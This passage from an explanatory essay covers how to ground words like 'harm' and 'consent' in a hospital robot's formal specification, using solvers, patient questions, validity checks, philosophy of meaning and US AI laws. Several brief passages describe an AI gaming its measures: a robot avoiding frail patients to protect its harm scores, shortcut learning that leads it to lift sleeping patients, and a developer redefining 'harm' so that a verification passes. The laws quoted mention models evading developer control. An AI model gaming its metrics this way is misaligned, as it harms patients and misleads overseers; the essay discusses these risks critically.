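| Label both concepts in every situation except the empty corridor | 1 | Labelling concepts throughout |

The second task is more useful than its four remaining mappings suggest, because all four get Person right in every situation, which would be enough for the touching rule. They differ only in whether they count the floor as wet when somebody is standing on it. But labelling when to address a person is very nearly the same as labelling where a person is, so the task saves little labelling work.

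Another remedy makes the ambiguity visible without resolving it. Engineers train several networks that all get Halt right and encourage them to differ on the concepts. If the networks were spread evenly over the 27 ways, two-thirds of them would report a person whenever the corridor wasn't empty. The robot's threshold for a possible person is about 0.001, so it would treat every puddle as a possible person. The robot would be safe but slow, and the hospital would have to pay for training several networks without learning which is right.

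Consent is even more vulnerable to shortcuts, because the observed outcomes are only indirect evidence of it. Suppose the hospital trains a Consent predicate from complaints, using the rule that a patient complains exactly when the robot touches them without consent. Because sleeping patients don't complain, a network could fit every record by predicting consent whenever a patient is asleep, and the robot would learn to lift patients at night. Here the rule itself is false, since many people who object say nothing, so a network that fits the records under this rule can't recover the intended meaning.

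Direct labels are the most dependable remedy for both problems, but they still require people to decide what each word means. For example, someone has to decide whether to label an image of a sedated patient whose relative is nodding as "consent".

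## Testing whether the mapping says what people meant

Two nurses can see that they disagree when they label the image of the sedated patient differently. But engineers who each write a formula for consent may never notice a disagreement, because their formulas all look reasonable and nobody compares them situation by situation. A computer can compare two formulas by searching for a state in which they give different results. The engineers then turn that state into a short story and ask patients whether the word "consent" applies.

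### Sixteen states, four disagreements

Take a simplified model of the ward with four yes-or-no variables: whether the patient spoke a yes to being lifted, whether her record says yes, whether she is awake now, and whether she withdrew. These give 2⁴ = 16 states. Two candidate groundings of Consent are:

- A := record says yes ∧ ¬withdrew
- B := spoke yes ∧ awake ∧ ¬withdrew

The engineers use a solver, a program that finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. They give it the formula (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), which is true exactly where the groundings disagree. Each time the solver returns a state, the engineers exclude that state and run the solver again. Here it finds four states and then proves that there are no others.

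The example is small enough to check by hand. If the patient withdrew, both groundings say no, which accounts for eight states. In the other eight, A depends only on the record, and B only on whether she spoke a yes and is awake. The patient has not withdrawn in any of these four distinguishing cases:

| Case | Spoke yes | Record says yes | Awake | A | B | Question for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
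| Forgotten entry | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | You told a nurse that the robot may lift you, but she forgot to enter it. You are awake when it arrives. Have you consented to the lift? |
| Wrong entry, awake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | You never agreed to let the robot lift you, but your record says you did. You are awake when it arrives. Have you consented to the lift? |
| Wrong entry, asleep | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | You never agreed to let the robot lift you, but your record says you did. You are asleep when it arrives. Have you consented to the lift? |
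| Asleep after agreeing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | You told a nurse that the robot may lift you, and she entered it. You are asleep when it arrives. Have you consented to the lift? |

The questions use the word "consent", as the rule does. "Would you mind being lifted?" would be about the patient's attitude, which is only one thing "consent" might mean.

The solver also needs the world model's constraints, or it will return states that can't happen. If the hospital's software couldn't store a yes without a recording of the patient saying it, the two wrong entries would be impossible, and only two disagreements would remain.

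A state can separate two formulas without helping a person choose between them. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) give the example of the date 10-10-2012, which may distinguish two date patterns but doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. The order is obvious in 22-04-2012. They therefore let a language model suggest examples alongside the computed ones, and they show people two examples at a time because contrasts help people notice details.

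### Which disagreements matter

The groundings disagree in four of the sixteen states, but that fraction depends on how the engineers chose the variables. If they recorded whether each withdrawal was spoken or signalled, the model would have 24 states. The groundings would still disagree in four, so the share would fall from a quarter to a sixth even though nothing on the ward had changed.

It's more useful to estimate how often each case occurs and what a mistake would cost. Suppose that out of 1,000 planned lifts, 40 involve a forgotten entry, three a wrong entry with the patient awake, one a wrong entry with the patient asleep, and 90 a patient who is asleep after agreeing. Count a needless delay as a cost of 1 and a lift without consent as a cost of 200. (All these figures are invented.)

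If patients side with B about the forgotten entries, using A causes a loss of 40 × 1 = 40 from delays. If they also side with B about the wrong entries, using A adds a loss of 4 × 200 = 800, although wrong entries are only a tenth as common.

If a hospital can ask patients about only one case, it should be the sleeping patient who agreed. If patients say this isn't consent, a robot using A makes 90 lifts without consent, at a cost of 18,000. If they say it is, a robot using B causes 90 needless delays.

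### More than two readings

A third engineer might propose grounding C, "spoke yes and not withdrew", which ignores both the record and whether the patient is awake. Two questions can separate all three groundings: whether there is consent when the entry was forgotten, and whether there is consent when the patient is asleep after agreeing. The answers are no and yes under A, yes and no under B, and yes to both under C. A patient who answers no to both rejects all three, perhaps because she thinks consent requires both a record and an awake patient.

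Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, automate the choice of questions. Their example is the rule "a professor cannot teach colleagues", which doesn't define "colleague". When they asked GPT-5.2 to formalise the rule, the model produced six different readings, including every other professor, professors who teach a course together, and people who work on the same project. Three test situations were enough to tell all six apart. Because k yes-or-no questions can produce at most 2ᵏ patterns of answers, telling N readings apart takes at least log₂ N questions, rounded up. It never takes more than N − 1 if every pair of readings disagrees on at least one situation.

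Finding such questions takes little computing time. Cunha and Macedo's fastest method produced a complete set for each of 228 test problems in under half a second, though not always the smallest set. When a program chose each question based on the previous answers, about four questions were enough on average for problems with 4 to 28 candidates. But the answers came from a program that always had access to the intended reading and never made a mistake.

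Prasad and colleagues compared people who read candidate formalizations with people who judged examples instead. In one study, each problem had a description of who may do what to which documents or machines, plus four formal policies, one of them correct. This is fairly close to the hospital's problem. Of the participants who read the policies, 40% to 46% chose the correct one, depending on the problem. Of those who judged example requests, 60% to 70% ended up with the correct policy, although the difference was statistically clear in only some of the comparisons. In another study, none of the candidate patterns for dates was correct. Only 26% of people who read the patterns rejected them all, compared with 66% to 70% of people who judged examples.

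Judging examples is therefore better than asking nurses to approve a formula, but about a third of participants still got the wrong result on problems with a known right answer. To limit the effect of mistakes, Prasad and colleagues reject a candidate only after two answers count against it, and they let people answer "unsure".

Engineers may also be tempted to choose the grounding under which their robot passes. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, guard against this when translating English descriptions of Java programs into automatic checks. They keep the most likely reading that the program passes and the most likely one that it fails, then choose between them using a case on which they disagree. Assuming that the program is correct would hide the bugs the check is meant to find. The hospital could do the same by always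 including a plausible grounding under which the verifier finds a violation.

### Reading the answers

Suppose 95 of 100 patients say that a wrong entry isn't consent, and 95 say that a forgotten entry doesn't cancel consent. That rules out A. If most also say that a patient who agreed and then fell asleep has consented, that rules out B and leaves C as the only candidate.

Now suppose that they split 50 to 50 on the sleeping patient. The split alone doesn't reveal whether patients hold two firm views or are guessing. To find out, the hospital can ask the same patients again two weeks later. Here are two possible results, both invented:

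| Answers on the two occasions | Stable split | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, then yes | 45 | 25 |
| No, then no | 45 | 25 |
| Yes, then no | 5 | 25 |
| No, then yes | 5 | 25 |

In both columns, half the patients say yes each time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, separates the two results by correcting for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patients who gave the same answer twice, and pₑ is the share expected to do so by chance. Because half answered yes each time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For the stable split, κ = (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and for the noise, κ = (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.

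Kappa is misleading when nearly everyone agrees. If 94 patients say yes both times and the other six change their answers, three in each direction, kappa is about −0.03, even though 97 of the 100 patients say yes each time. The hospital should look at the percentages first and use kappa only when the answers are split.

A stable split in the answers suggests that "consent" covers two concepts. Some patients may mean a permission that stands until they withdraw it, and others an agreement that only a waking person can maintain. Averaging the answers would produce a concept that nobody holds, so the engineers should write a predicate for each concept and let whoever has the authority decide which one the rule uses. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest using several safety specifications when one adequate specification is hard to write.

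Before splitting the word, the engineers should check whether the story is ambiguous. Half the patients may have imagined an urgent lift and the other half a routine one, and each group would probably imagine the same kind of lift again two weeks later. If the disagreement disappears when the engineers add to the story that the lift can wait, the patients already agreed about the word.

Random variation in the answers usually means that the question is confusing, and rewriting it takes little effort. If the answers still vary at random after several rewrites, patients may have no settled view of that case, and the hospital then has to choose a meaning itself.

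### Does the harm score measure harm?

The robot's entry for harm needs a different kind of test because WorseOff depends on a ten-point wellbeing scale. Two engineers can agree on the formula even if the scale measures the wrong thing. Social scientists have long had this problem with ideas they can't observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. They call such an idea a construct, and say a measurement has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to.

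Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to research on fairness in computer systems. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to the evaluation of generative AI. They distinguish four levels, which fit the ward as follows:

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by "harm".
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition, here the entry for WorseOff.
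- The measurement instruments are the wellbeing questionnaire and the simulation of the porter.
- The measurements are the resulting scores.

If the definition is kept separate from the instruments, patients can object to it without reading any software. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to an instrument. For example, two popular tests for stereotypes in language models relied on online workers who had no precise definition and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

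They list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The ward examples here are invented:

| Check | What it asks | Applied to WorseOff |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable? | A nurse reads the definition and the questionnaire and says what seems odd |
| Content validity | Does it cover the important parts of the concept, and nothing else? | Patients point out that the scale omits fear and embarrassment |
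| Convergent validity | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same thing? | Scores should fall when an independent examination finds new injuries |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Scores shouldn't simply track how ill patients were, or how much they dislike robots |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what people already know? | A hard gripper should do worse than a padded one |
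| Predictive validity | Does it predict related events outside the measure? | Patients whom the robot left worse off should ask for more pain relief the next day |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The robot may avoid frail patients to protect its scores, leaving them to wait longer |

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence when both leave out the same thing. WorseOff, for example, already fails the content check, but it could still pass the convergent check if the examination also leaves out fear and embarrassment.

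The scale must also be reliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models used as judges, describes reliability in terms of how stable scores are over time. If a nurse scores the same video of a lift at 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday, the scores vary too much to detect the one-point loss in the definition of WorseOff. Even a stable scale can measure the wrong thing, such as dislike of robots.

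Wallach and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence, but they set no passing threshold. They also say that a new context requires new checks, so a scale that works on a surgical ward would need testing again before the hospital used it for children.

### Language models as finders and judges of cases

Asking patients is slow, and many are too ill to answer a dozen questions. Language models could help by finding cases or by answering them, and there is better evidence for using them to find cases.

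GPT-5.2, for example, read "colleague" in six ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in the written principles that AI companies give their models. In scenarios where five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to frequently violate OpenAI's specification. Some of these scenarios exposed direct conflicts between principles. Three leading models also judged whether answers complied with the specification, and they agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted its wording differently.

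Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but a majority vote is a poor way to resolve it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example where the most common formalisation was wrong. The program was meant to return the position of a number smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there was none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the most common formalisation accepted −1, although 0 is smaller than 6.

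The evidence on models as substitutes for human judges is mixed. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short stories about insurance claims that depended on the ordinary meaning of a word. About 30 people had already judged each story. The best model, GPT-4, matched the majority of people 83% of the time, after the researchers picked the best wording of the question and fitted a cut-off to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

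In one story, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

The researchers also asked each question in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" or adding a "not". The verdict stayed the same across all nine versions for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. That makes the models look worse than they are, since some versions contained double negatives, which confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 stories. Still, an engineer who favored a particular grounding could try different wordings until the model's verdict supported it.

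GPT-4 is long out of date, and most of the other models were small. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used stronger models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave them invented personalities to play. One test repeated an experiment on deception by Sommers. A customer buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The clerk lies either about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle, or about whether the purchase earns points. These are the average ratings of the customer's consent on a scale from 1 to 7:

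| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

Like people, the models gave higher consent ratings after the lie about the points, but the difference between the two lies was only about a third as large. The models' ratings were also much lower. Their average for the lie about the points was far below the midpoint of 4, while people's was above it, so a hospital that used the models to decide whether such a customer had consented would get the opposite verdict.

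Arbel mainly tested the direction of such effects, and he concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. Knowing what matters is enough to choose which facts to vary in a story, but a grounding needs a yes-or-no answer. The hospital could reasonably use models to propose readings and try out questions, and leave the verdicts to people. A 2026 model might do better, and the hospital could check by giving it questions that patients have already answered.

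### The cases nobody asked about

A and B agree in twelve of the sixteen states. Both count one state as consent and eleven as no consent, and the solver never returns any of these twelve. But both groundings can be wrong in the same state. A patient who withdraws on Monday and agrees again on Tuesday has withdrawn at some point, so under both formulas she can never consent again. If her son pressured her into saying yes, both formulas may count that as consent, and no search of this model will expose the mistake because none of its variables represents pressure.

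One remedy is to ask about every state, whether or not the candidates disagree there. *Specification Construction Using Behaviours, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers* (2013) describes a method that needs no candidates. It groups situations that make the same basic formulas true, shows the user one situation from each group, and builds the specification from the groups the user accepts. The simplified ward would need sixteen questions, but a model with 20 yes-or-no variables could need more than a million. The method also assumes that one answer holds for the whole group, but a patient who agreed freely and one who agreed under pressure would be in the same group.

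Searches also usually have size limits. Cunha and Macedo's standard setting allowed at most three objects of each kind, so it would miss a disagreement that needed four robots. In their tests, raising the limit hardly changed the number of questions needed. That is reassuring for those models, but it doesn't prove that the search missed nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because testers can overlook serious failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. However, the hospital can only test whether a grounding matches what people mean by a word. If patients agree with a grounding in all four cases that distinguish it from its rival, their agreement supports it over that rival in this model, but the other twelve states remain untested.

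The hospital can reduce the risk by also asking about a few states where the groundings agree and by inviting patients to invent their own cases. A patient who asks "What if I said yes because my son was standing there?" has found a missing variable. The engineers should add it, search again, and keep every question and answer so they can repeat the test whenever the world model changes.

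## Who may decide what a word refers to

Some disagreements remain after every test. If patients stay evenly split on whether someone who agreed to be lifted and then fell asleep has consented, somebody has to choose which view the robot's rule will use. Several groups have a plausible claim to make that choice, but none has a good claim to decide everything about a word.

### Three decisions inside one word

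Fixing what "harm" refers to on the ward takes three decisions:

- Coverage is what the word should include, for example whether frightening a patient counts as harming her.
- The variable is what the world model tracks to measure it, such as the patient's heart rate or her own rating of her fear.
- The threshold is the value at which the predicate becomes true, such as a rise of 20 beats a minute (an invented figure).

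A patient doesn't need to know anything about sensors to say whether fear matters to her. A physiologist can judge how well heart rate tracks fear, but has no special authority to decide whether fear should count. Someone accountable for both missed cases and false alarms should set the threshold for detecting fear, because reducing one increases the other.

The choice of a variable or threshold can undo a decision about what a word covers. Suppose "harm" is meant to include fear, and engineers detect fear by a rise in heart rate above a threshold. Beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, slow the heart, so a patient who takes them may be terrified without reaching the threshold. Some of these patients' fear would then not count as "harm", although nobody decided to exclude it. A threshold of 80 extra beats per minute would exclude nearly everyone's fear. Whoever decides what the word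 covers therefore needs to see the variable and threshold tried out on real cases before the robot uses them.

### Who has a claim

Suppose the hospital wrote the robot's rule after two patients complained that it had turned them over in bed at night. They have a strong claim to a say in what "touch" refers to, because the rule exists to answer their complaint. If the engineers ground "touch" so that turning someone through a blanket doesn't count, the rule fails at its one purpose. But being able to explain what they meant doesn't entitle the two patients to decide for everyone else on the ward. Both may want the robot never to touch a sleeping patient, while the man in the next bed needs turning every two hours to prevent pressure sores.

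He never complained, and perhaps he can't speak. Patients with dementia, newborns, the porters who work beside the robot and next year's patients are in a similar position. A bad grounding harms them, and their silence is no evidence that they accept it. The dictionary's five-minute limit on certain consent already works against some of them, because the robot can hardly ever help a patient who can't communicate. This group's claim to a say is hard to act on because somebody has to speak for them, and a relative can easily mistake his own wishes for the patient's.

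Engineers make most of these choices already, because the program needs a number and nobody else has supplied one. They know which variables exist and what the sensors miss. They are also under pressure to get the robot through verification, and a narrow grounding is the easiest way to pass.

Domain experts and standards bodies can offer tested measurements, and a shared standard saves every hospital from running its own pain experiments. But a standard may contain a moral choice that looks like a measurement. The ISO contact limits, for instance, depend on how many people it is acceptable for a permitted force to hurt, which no pain study can determine.

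Legislatures and courts can bind people who disagree with them. They mostly work in public, and voters can replace legislators. But a statutory definition has to cover many situations that its drafters did not foresee, and courts usually see a case only after somebody has been hurt.

There are also reasons to let the AI system or its developer decide what a word refers to. A language model has learned from more uses of "harm" than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can judge a new case at any time. The developer knows the system well and may be liable if it injures someone. But both would be judging their own conduct. The model's interpretation of the word may also change with the next update, and a developer who controls the definitions could make its robot count as "harmless" by redefining "harm" rather than changing what the robot does.

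### Gold, harm and consent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument for deferring to experts on what a word refers to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both. When he says "elm", he still refers to elms, because some people in his community can tell the trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear or sell gold rings need the word "gold", for example, but only a few people need to know how to test for the metal. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and contrasts them with a hammer, which one person can use.

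Deferring to experts about what "gold" refers to makes sense because the metal has a nature they can discover and other speakers accept their correction. When a jeweller tells a man that his ring is brass, he stops calling it gold. If "harm" works the same way, the hospital should let the doctors decide what it refers to, but these reasons may not apply to "harm".

Deferring to a doctor works for detecting injuries but not for deciding whether humiliation counts as harm. Suppose a patient says that the robot did her no harm, and a doctor then finds that she is bleeding internally. She will almost certainly accept the correction. Suppose another patient says that the robot harmed her by pulling back her blanket in front of visitors, and the doctor finds no injury and tells her that she wasn't harmed. She has no reason to back down, because she never claimed to be injured.

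Deferring to experts works even less well for "consent". A doctor can assess whether a drowsy patient understands a question, and a lawyer knows which agreements a court will recognise. But the patient is the main witness to whether she agreed, and the hospital asks for her consent so that she has control over her own body. If experts could declare that she had consented when she says she hadn't, there would be little point in asking her. Deferring to ordinary speakers is also risky, since Sommers found that they often think people have consented even when somebody lied to get their agreement.

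Putnam thought that some words, such as "chair", don't work like "gold". Rast's *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement* adapts Putnam's ideas to value words and distinguishes a core meaning, the minimum that speakers share and need in order to coordinate. A broken hip surely belongs to the core of "harm". Doctors can be trusted with cases like that, but the hospital needs some other way to decide about the blanket.

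### When a dispute about a word is about what to do

Suppose a patient says a robot harmed her, and an engineer says it didn't. She means it left her worse off in a way she cares about, and he means it didn't injure her. Both statements can be true, but pointing this out won't end the argument.

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), Plunkett and Sundell explain how that can happen. They call a dispute canonical if what one speaker literally says entails that what the other says is false. The argument about the blanket isn't canonical, because "she has no injury" doesn't entail "she is no worse off". They argue that such a dispute can still express a genuine disagreement, since people disagree when their attitudes conflict, whatever their sentences literally mean. In a metalinguistic negotiation, the speakers are arguing about how to use a word. In the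 blanket case, they are arguing about whether a robot that must "never harm" anyone may expose a patient to visitors. Sundell and Plunkett's short summary, *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, includes disputes over how to make a vague term precise, so an argument about a threshold can also be a metalinguistic negotiation.

The hospital can find out what kind of dispute it has by asking both people to describe the incident without the disputed word, using only narrower words such as "injury", "fear" and "exposure". If they now disagree about whether the visitors could see her, they need evidence. If they agree on every fact but she still wants the robot to behave differently, they need a decision about the robot. If they also agree on how the robot should behave, either definition will do.

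Whoever has authority over patients' treatment should decide what "harm" means in the specification for a hospital's robot, because the definition affects how the robot treats patients. Dictionaries record how people use the word, which doesn't determine how the robot should act. If an engineer writes his own definition into the specification, he settles any dispute over the word without having convinced the people who disagree with him.

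Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word's meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dispute about values. Two clerks on the ward might negotiate over whether "harm" on a form includes broken glasses only because they want their totals to match. Nurses who define harm identically might still disagree about whether lifting a patient is worth a bruise. So even if everyone agreed on the definitions, the hospital would still have arguments about what its robot should do, although the engineers would know that the word wasn't the cause.

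### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Two US states have recently had to turn a word for very large harms into numbers. California enacted SB 53, a law about the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

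- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same numbers and conditions.

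The thresholds are exact numbers, but neither law's list of definitions explains "serious injury" or "single incident". If a powerful model that controlled robots in 60 hospitals escaped its developer's control and broke one patient's wrist in each hospital, a court would have to decide whether a broken wrist is a serious injury, and whether this was one incident or 60. The laws also don't combine deaths with property damage. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would cross neither threshold, because each requires "more than" its number.

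The New York law also uses "person" and "people" differently. It defines "person" to include companies and associations, because developers are usually companies, but it counts victims as "people". A lawyer would probably never confuse the two, but a program that treated "people" as the plural of "person" might include companies in the casualty count.

Even a careful summary can change what a definition covers. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's casualty threshold but not fit this description.

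The casualty threshold changed in both states while the dollar threshold stayed the same:

| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, earlier version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion |
| New York, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

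If the two thresholds describe equally bad events, one casualty is equivalent to about $10 million of property in the earlier versions and about $20 million in the later ones. Legislators probably did not mean to double this rate, or to set one at all.

California's earlier figure appears in another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, the AI developer Anthropic supported it, and business groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The committee's September synopsis lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list omits the new casualty count, presumably because halving the count widened the definition.

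New York took the figure of 50 from California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole bill with California's law or to veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. The number has authority because elected officials chose it, but they seem to have chosen it to match California's law.

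They were also negotiating over what developers must do. The original bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The amended law has no such ban and relies mainly on published safety plans and reports, so it requires less of developers even though it counts smaller disasters as catastrophic. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. This fits Plunkett and Sundell's account well, because the argument over what to call a catastrophe was part of the argument over developers' duties.

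In both states, the legislature settled coverage and the casualty threshold but left much of the measurement to the companies. A large developer must publish its own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If it materially changes its safety plan, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore at least see how the companies use their discretion.

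California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers every year, but it doesn't have to review the other definitions or the figure of 50. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of its law. Only the attorney general can sue under either law, so a victim with a broken wrist can't ask a court to rule that the injury was "serious".

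### Who interprets a statute's words

When a federal law in the United States is unclear, the agency that applies it and the courts may read it differently. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, judges had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They may consider the agency's view, but they can't accept it just because the wording is ambiguous.

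Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that interpreting ambiguous laws is the courts' job and agencies have no special competence in it. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent is close to Putnam's argument. She asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", a word in the law on biological medicines. The Food and Drug Administration had drawn the line at more than 40 amino acids. Kagan thought Congress would usually want an agency's scientists, rather than judges, to answer such questions.

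The decision separates the question of what a word covers from questions of measurement, much as the hospital should. Judges have the final say on what a statutory word covers, but they still defer to agencies on findings of fact, such as how much of a chemical causes illness. Congress can also expressly authorise an agency to define a term or set a number, and a court then checks whether the agency stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. So if Congress wants experts to choose a threshold for "harm", it should say so in the law.

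*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't govern how state courts read California's or New York's law. It also doesn't settle whether judges or scientists are better at deciding what a word covers. That probably depends on the word, since a chemist can contribute more on "protein" than on "reasonable".

### Deliberation, and who gets to take part

In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe AI system, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and collective deliberation should ideally determine those criteria. One possible result is a societal risk curve, which sets how many harmful events of each severity people will tolerate per year. The hospital's curve might allow one bruise a month and one fracture in 20 years (both figures are invented). A curve avoids a problem with a single threshold like California's, under which an incident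 that kills 50 people doesn't count as catastrophic but one that kills 51 does.

Another option is to define harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. This could help with cases nobody has foreseen, but someone would still have to choose the wise humans.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding research on how to organise such deliberation. Ammann asks how choices about risk can be legitimate to the people they affect, and how those people can contest them later. The aim is specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. Ammann's programme funds six teams, including Markus Brill's on combining people's safety preferences, Aviv Ovadya's on deliberation about AI specifications, and Cullen O'Keefe's on AI that follows the law.

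Combining people's views is harder than counting votes. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether a drowsy patient consented when she nodded at a robot's offer to lift her. All three accept that she consented only if she both understood the offer and agreed to it.

| Panel member | Did she agree? | Did she understand? | Did she consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients' advocate | Yes | No | No |
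| Former patient | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each of the two conditions, both pass and the patient counts as having consented, but if it votes directly on the conclusion, she doesn't. Researchers who study group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. The chair could get either result by choosing which question to put to a vote, so the hospital should set the procedure beforehand. For consent to touching, it could require a yes by both methods.

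A panel also needs members, and choosing them raises the problem of who counts. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, faced an extreme version of it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI system that chooses actions by predicting how every human would rate the possible futures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combining the ratings. Write D for the set of humans whose ratings count. He suggests that the members of D at one step could decide by consensus who belongs to it at the next:

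Dₜ₊₁ = everyone whom the members of Dₜ agree to be human

This would let the set grow. Hibbard wants it to include new kinds of beings who deserve a say, and he worries that an AI system might keep serving the values of a past century.

A rule that defines who is human by asking those who already count as human is circular. It can work once somebody supplies the first set, D₀, just as a club can elect new members once it has founders, but it doesn't determine who should be in D₀. If D₀ leaves out people with severe dementia, they have no vote on their own admission, and the mistake may be permanent. Existing members can also be removed. If they need everyone's agreement to stay, one hostile member can expel all the others, and if they need only a majority, 51 members out of 100 can expel the other 49.

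Hibbard knows that majorities can be cruel, and points out that slavery survived in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy. He still tends to trust the general population more than written rules and the few judges who interpret them. Trusting the population may be reasonable for choosing between futures, but it is a poor way to decide who gets basic protection, because the robot on the ward should have to avoid hurting a patient whether or not anyone votes to protect her.

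### Decision rights for the hospital robot

The hospital can now give each decision to the group best placed to make it. All the details of this arrangement are invented.

| Decision | Who decides | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of "person" | The designation protects every living human being | A ward panel may add borderline cases but can't remove anyone |
| Coverage of "harm" and "consent" | The ward panel | It can't go below what the law requires |
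| Variables | Engineers propose them, and clinicians approve them | The panel first sees cases in which the variable gives the wrong answer |
| Thresholds | The hospital's board, which answers for both injuries and missed care | It must explain in writing any departure from the panel's advice or from a recognised standard |
| Whether a patient agrees to a lift | The patient | Clinicians assess whether she can understand the question |
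| Readings and test cases proposed by an AI system or the developer | Neither has a vote | The panel can use their suggestions, labelled with their source |

The ward panel has twelve members. Six are recent patients chosen by lot, three are advocates for patients who can't speak for themselves, and three are ward staff. The draw keeps members from picking their successors, which avoids part of Hibbard's problem. The hospital still chooses the advocates, so it should publish how it chose them. The two patients who complained about the robot at night speak to the panel first but have no veto.

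Every decision comes with written reasons. They state which cases the decision settles, which grounding the panel or board rejected, the best objection to the choice, and when the next review is due. Like the developers in California and New York, the hospital publishes each change with a justification within 30 days. For the patient who agreed to a lift and then fell asleep, the entry might read:

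> A patient's agreement to be lifted doesn't count while she is asleep, unless she agreed to be lifted or turned in her sleep. We rejected the view that any agreement lasts until she withdraws it. The best objection is that waking patients disturbs their rest. Seven members voted for this entry and five against. It is due for review in six months.

This protects the two patients who complained. The man in the next bed can agree in advance to being turned at night if he can communicate, and if he can't, nurses turn him.

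A patient, relative or member of staff who thinks the robot applied an entry wrongly can appeal to a patients' advocate, who checks the robot's log within a day. If they think the entry itself is wrong, the appeal goes to a reviewer from outside the hospital who took no part in the original decision and has two weeks to answer. The reviewer can cancel a variable or a threshold, but must send a question about coverage back to the panel with reasons. The patient can still go to court.

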